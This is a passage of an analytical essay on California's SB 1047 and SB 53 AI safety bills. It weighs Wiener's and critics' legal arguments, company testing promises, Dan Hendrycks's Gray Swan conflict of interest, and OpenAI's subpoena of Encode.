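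**New liability.** Wiener argued that anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer, whatever the model's size. SB 1047 let only the Attorney General enforce its safety duties, so Wiener called the liability it created "profoundly smaller" than what developers already faced. Ramaswamy replied that contracts between developers and users usually limit existing liability, and cited a 2022 California Supreme Court decision that bars some negligence claims for purely financial loss. Neither limit would help developers much in the disasters SB 1047 was about, because people poisoned by a chemical weapon suffer more than financial loss and have no contract with the company whose model helped make it.

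But a16z was right that the bill created new liability. Ordinary negligence law does not make a company write a safety protocol, hire an auditor or report incidents, and it imposes no fines. The final text said the bill's duties were in addition to those in other laws, so developers would have faced both its narrow liability and the broad liability they already had. Wiener's comparison makes it sound as if the narrow one would have replaced the broad one.

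Wiener also understated what the state could do. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer failed to test its model or take precautions "and if a catastrophe then occurs". According to the Assembly committee's analysis from two weeks earlier, the Attorney General could also ask a court to halt a developer's work, or have a model deleted, because of "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The analysis described no such condition on fines. Calvin's overview supports this reading, because it presents the limit on fines as a change made in August. Even after that change, the harm that could trigger a fine did not have to be a catastrophe. Wiener's mistake weakened his case, because a law that applied only after a catastrophe would have added little to the negligence law he was relying on.

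Wiener said companies would gain nothing by leaving California because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. "Miami and Austin are not a thing," he added. The law firm Morgan Lewis read the bill the same way in *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024). Ramaswamy pointed out that the bill did not say this, and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. He was right about the wording, since even the final text defines a developer as someone who trains a covered model, without mentioning business in California.

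Ramaswamy's two main legal objections are in tension. He claimed that developers could avoid the bill by leaving California, but also that it burdened interstate commerce so heavily that it violated the US Constitution. The less the bill reached outside California, the weaker the constitutional objection is. His evidence that companies would leave was mostly about other things, such as Tesla's move to Texas and the loss of technology jobs in San Francisco and San Jose in 2023. His best example was that Apple and Meta had recently held back AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. That suggests companies might withhold some models from Californians, not that they would move their offices.

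Wiener answered the fear of a compulsory "kill switch" for open-source models by saying that he had never meant it to cover copies outside a developer's control, and that recent amendments made this "crystal clear". The amendments were not quite that clear. The June definition of a full shutdown limited the duty to copies the developer controlled, but, as Ramaswamy noticed, it also listed "a covered model" without that limit. Wiener added the missing words in August.

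Ramaswamy was less careful about who would have to comply. He warned that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, though the bill put its safety duties on whoever did the original training or a very large amount of further training. He also counted three existing models as over the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold was for further training of a model that was already covered, and no covered model was known to exist. However, the June text set no minimum cost for this further training, so it lacked a protection that Wiener had been telling small companies they had. He added a minimum of $10 million in August.

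Open-source developers still faced a harder problem. The final text required developers to take reasonable care to stop modified copies of a model from causing critical harm, but a company that publishes a model cannot take it back or stop people from removing its safeguards. For a sufficiently dangerous model, reasonable care might have meant not publishing it. Wiener could fairly say that his bill did not ban open-source AI, but it might have prevented some releases, which was part of its purpose if the danger was real.

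### What the companies had promised

Wiener repeatedly argued that SB 1047 asked large companies to do only what they had already promised. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and protect unreleased model weights from theft. The tests would cover biological and cyber risks as well as broader effects on society. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a US Senate subcommittee that it was "vital" for companies to follow safety requirements, including testing by outsiders. He said OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before releasing it.

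These promises are good evidence that testing was feasible but weaker evidence that the danger was real. A company might promise to test for bioweapons because it is worried, the White House has asked, or the promise is easy to make and looks responsible. The promises would have been more useful in court. A company that has publicly named a danger would struggle to claim later that nobody could have foreseen it, and a precaution that seven competitors have agreed to take is hard to call unreasonable.

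If the companies were already testing their models, though, legislators could fairly ask why a law was needed. Wiener answered that voluntary commitments to test can change when a company gets new leadership or faces more competition. That is a sensible reason to write a promise into law, but the bill asked for more than the companies had promised, because they had not agreed to let the Attorney General judge whether their testing was good enough.

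In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any provision of the bill and that OpenAI had already committed to the testing it required. OpenAI could consistently support testing and oppose a state law requiring it. But Kwon's objections would apply to almost any state law on frontier AI, so they gave legislators little help in deciding whether the bill's duties were reasonable.

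### SB 53 and the suit against OpenAI

When Wiener tried again in 2025, he dropped the general duty of care. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill shortly before it passed. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, incident reports, whistleblower protections and the plan for a public computing cluster, but it did not ban releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Late amendments also removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

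SB 53 made each large company publish and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risk, rather than meet a standard set by the state. The developer in the hypothetical case would have to describe its tests and summarise the results, but nothing in SB 53 would stop it from releasing the model. The law makes companies keep their own promises, which is close to what Wiener had said SB 1047 would do. It is a weaker protection than a state standard because a company can promise little and still comply.

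Wiener said in his statement for the committee's analysis that the bill would show that "safety does not stifle success". He did not argue that the duty of care had been a mistake or explain why companies no longer needed one, but the veto is enough to explain why it was dropped. SB 53 kept a trace of the older argument in its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only risks that are "foreseeable and material".

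A court may now test Wiener's claim that developers were already liable. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face that July. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That is very close to the language of negligence, and it suggests that the state did not need SB 1047 to sue an AI developer. But SB 53 was in force by the time of the break-in, so the case will support Wiener's claim about the law in 2024 only if the state wins on grounds that already existed then.

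SB 1047 also might not have done much to prevent the break-in. It happened during an evaluation, which the bill's ban on dangerous releases did not cover, although the bill's other safety duties would have applied if the model was large enough. SB 53 deals more directly with models used inside a company. It requires large developers to say how they manage the risks of internal use and to send the state regular summaries. But most of the incidents they must report involve death or injury, so they may not have had to report a break-in that hurt nobody.

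## The dispute over Dan Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan

Legislators heard much of the case for SB 1047 from experts they had to trust. In July 2024, critics argued that one of them, Dan Hendrycks, had a financial reason to support the bill. Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund co-sponsored the bill, and he also owned part of Gray Swan, a new company that sold tools for testing AI models.

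### From the launch to the divestment

Hendrycks testified before the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July. In his opening statement, as transcribed by CalMatters, he named the Center and the Action Fund and listed some of his research. He didn't mention Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded that had not yet launched publicly. Ion Stoica, who spoke against the bill at the same hearing, named four companies he had co-founded and said that three of them were commercialising AI. Stoica may have been giving his credentials rather than declaring an interest, but the committee learned what businesses he was in.

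Gray Swan launched on 16 July. By the next day Hendrycks was replying on X to accusations of a conflict of interest, and on 19 July Pirate Wires (2024) published an article by Brandon Gorrell that set them out in full.

Gorrell's best argument was that an accounting firm such as PwC could do the outside audits the bill required only by using test data already collected with a tool like Gray Swan's product Shade. Gray Swan could therefore profit from the audits without carrying one out. Gorrell added that if its tools became the usual way to test a model, Hendrycks would have great influence over which models counted as safe.

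Hendrycks had replied on X that the bill's audits were of the PwC type, in which auditors ask "did you actually do the stuff you said you did", not whether the testing was good enough. He wrote that Gray Swan had no intention or plan to offer them, and that as an adviser he was not involved in any such work. Gorrell called these answers "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". Gray Swan could change its plans, and its website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", so he was more than an adviser.

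In a statement on 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) took no position on SB 1047, said that it was not and would not become a compliance auditor, and promised not to design products to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements. It also announced that Hendrycks had "decided to divest his entire financial stake" to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, and would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity.

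### What the bill required, and when

Both sides argued mostly about audits, but the bill's drafts show that Gray Swan's most likely source of income was the testing requirement. That requirement was already in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the text that Wiener introduced in February. The committee's analysis and the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that the audit requirement changed several times.

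| Version | Testing by the developer | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Required after training, unless the developer had already ruled out a hazardous capability | "As appropriate"; the state would accredit outside firms to certify good practice |
| June, after the privacy committee's amendments | Required for every covered model | A certificate from an accredited auditor before use or release, from 2028 |
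| July | Required for every covered model | One a year, from 2028 |
| August and final text | Required for every covered model | One a year, from 2026 |

Outside audits became compulsory under the bill two weeks before Hendrycks testified. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented the change as the committee's own idea and did not credit the Center or anyone else. That is some evidence against the suspicion that Hendrycks put the requirement in the bill to create business for his company, although the sponsors could have asked for it privately.

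Hendrycks described the audits fairly accurately, since in July the bill called for an "independent audit of compliance". But the bill required a testing procedure that took "reasonable care" to find out whether a model posed an unreasonable risk. An auditor could hardly confirm that a company had met this requirement without forming some view of whether its tests were good enough.

Gray Swan's promise to stay out of auditing left most of the conflict of interest in place. Even if legislators had deleted the audits, developers of covered models would still have needed tests, and Gray Swan sold a testing tool. The company said it wanted to make products for all AI developers, "regardless of their size and scale", which would include the few that the bill covered. Only Hendrycks's divestment dealt with this part of the conflict.

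The market would have been small by the industry's standards. METR's Chris Painter had put the cost of early safety tests at no more than several million dollars a model. If six companies each released two covered models a year and spent $3 million testing each one, they would spend a total of $36 million a year, much of it on their own staff and some of it on tests they had already promised the White House. But even a tenth of that total would have mattered to Gray Swan, which Gorrell reported had won a British government contract worth about £129,000.

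Gorrell's claim about power is weaker. Under the final text, a state agency would have issued guidance on preventing critical harm and binding rules for audits, including rules to protect auditors' independence. A nine-member board would have had to approve both, and no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. That ban might not have covered shares in a firm that only sold tests. Still, Gray Swan could not have set the standard alone. It would have had to persuade developers, auditors and the state that its tests were worth using.

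California legislators later returned to the question of who should check AI companies and how independent the checkers must be. CIO Dive described SB 813, a bill on how outside organisations could assess AI systems, and AB 1405, a bill that includes standards for auditors' independence. According to the digest of AB 1405 on CalMatters, the state would keep a public register of AI auditors from 2029, and people could report misconduct by registered auditors.

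### What the stake was worth, and whether he gave it up

Nobody seems to have published a value for Hendrycks's share of Gray Swan. The $20 million figure that sometimes appears in accounts of the dispute comes from Scott Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten, which praised Hendrycks for giving away about that much "AI company equity". Alexander corrected this in a footnote, writing that the Gray Swan stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount" and that the $20 million was equity in Elon Musk's xAI that Hendrycks said he had turned down.

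There is also little public confirmation that the divestment went through. Gray Swan announced a decision to divest, and in November 2024 *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reported only that Hendrycks had said he would do so. Alexander's footnote describes the divestment in the past tense, but he was writing from the supporters' side and gave no date or recipient for the shares. Hendrycks probably did give up the stake, since former colleagues could easily have exposed a false announcement, and it would have been very damaging to him. A dated company statement that he no longer held any shares would have confirmed this.

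Hendrycks arranged his other company posts to avoid this kind of dispute. He became xAI's safety adviser in 2023, and told TIME that he took a salary of $1 a year and no equity to avoid conflicts of interest. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), from the organisers of a Singapore conference on AI, still described the post in those terms in April 2025. In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, with which he had built the weapons-knowledge test he mentioned to the committee. He told Goldman that this job paid $12 a year, again with no equity.

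These arrangements make his stake in Gray Swan look like a careless exception. Hendrycks had refused shares in xAI because of how they might look, so he should have foreseen how shares in a testing company would look while he was lobbying for a law that required tests. A token salary also doesn't remove every interest, since he was still advising Musk, whose company competed with OpenAI and supported the bill. But xAI would have had to obey the same law if it trained a large enough model, so it is hard to say whether SB 1047 would have helped or hurt it.

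### The money on the other side

The bill's opponents had far more money at stake. OpenAI, Google and Meta would have had to pay for the tests and audits and could have faced fines of tens of millions of dollars. Andreessen Horowitz registered its opposition at the hearing where Hendrycks testified. Everyone involved knew that the firm invests in AI companies, so nobody could accuse it of hiding this.

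Fei-Fei Li's case is closer to Hendrycks's. Li, a Stanford professor and one of the best-known AI researchers, claimed in a Fortune article that the bill would badly damage open-source AI. Nancy Pelosi and the members of Congress who wrote to Newsom cited the article. Alexander quoted a passage pointing out that neither Fortune nor the politicians mentioned that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Li should have told Fortune's readers about her investors if Hendrycks should have told the committee about Gray Swan.

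Money does not explain everyone's position. Anthropic and xAI would have faced the same duties as OpenAI, yet xAI supported the bill and Anthropic ended up mildly in favour. Alexander disliked the bill's opponents and readily speculated about their motives, but he could not work out why Ron Conway, an investor and major ally of Newsom's, had opposed it. Conway had some AI investments, but no more than many other people, and may have believed that the bill was bad for innovation.

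### How much an interest should count

A financial interest is a good reason to give a witness's opinion less weight. If a disinterested expert would endorse the bill 80 percent of the time when the danger is real and 20 percent of the time when it is not, an endorsement should multiply a listener's odds that the danger is real by 80/20, or four. If another expert stands to profit and would endorse the bill 80 percent of the time in either case, the multiplier is 80/80, or one, so the endorsement should leave the listener's odds unchanged.

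Even this worst case would only justify disregarding Hendrycks's testimony. It wouldn't be evidence that the danger is imaginary, and the critics who treated the Gray Swan affair as a reason to reject the bill mistook it for such evidence.

Hendrycks's conflict of interest was far from the worst kind. His Center had organised the statement on extinction more than a year before Gray Swan launched, and when he had to choose, he agreed to give up the shares and went on running the Center. His convictions are a better reason than his shares for discounting what he told the committee. He had told TIME that an international AI arms race would have an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that could kill most or all of humanity. Anyone who knew that could have guessed that he would call SB 1047 "crucial and necessary", so hearing him say it told them very little. The Center's funders had similar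 worries. Gorrell reported that it had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a grave threat.

Legislators could check some of what Hendrycks told the committee without relying on his word. He argued that voluntary promises were unreliable because Meta and Microsoft had disbanded teams working on responsible AI and safety staff had left OpenAI, events that legislators could check in the newspapers. They could also consult people with no stake in Gray Swan, such as Painter. On 7 August 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the Legislature that SB 1047 was "the bare minimum for effective regulation" (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*).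 Their letter was also testimony rather than a test result, but it meant that the bill's supporters could have made their case without Hendrycks's testimony.

The arguments of the bill's opponents should also be judged separately from their financial interests. Li's warning about open-source models was partly a claim about what the bill's shutdown rule required, which readers could check against the text regardless of who had invested in her company. Stoica had founded AI companies, but that doesn't weaken his argument that the state should pay for better benchmarks before making tests compulsory.

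Hendrycks should have told legislators about his stake in Gray Swan when he asked them to rely partly on his standing as a researcher who ran a nonprofit. Some of them would have wanted to know. Disclosing it in one sentence on 2 July would have done him little harm and left Gorrell with much less of a story.

### OpenAI's subpoena to Encode

Encode Justice had faced attacks on its motives before the dispute over Gray Swan. At the July hearing, its vice-president Sunny Gandhi told the committee that opponents had undermined the group's professional credibility, threatened its people and questioned "the legitimacy of our voice".

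The argument resumed in 2025, when the group, by then called Encode, was campaigning for SB 53. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Encode had filed a brief opposing the company's plans to restructure. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for the Center's Action Fund. Calvin disclosed this in October, writing that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand for material including his private messages with California legislators. He denied that Musk was behind Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive who had written to Wiener against SB 1047, replied that the company had good reason to ask who was funding a group that had taken Musk's side in court.

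OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk had paid for the brief, since secret funding from him would have made Encode less independent in the case. It is much harder to see why answering that question required Calvin's messages to legislators about SB 53, a safety bill. Legislators could judge the bill by reading it, and their judgment would have been the same whoever funded Encode.
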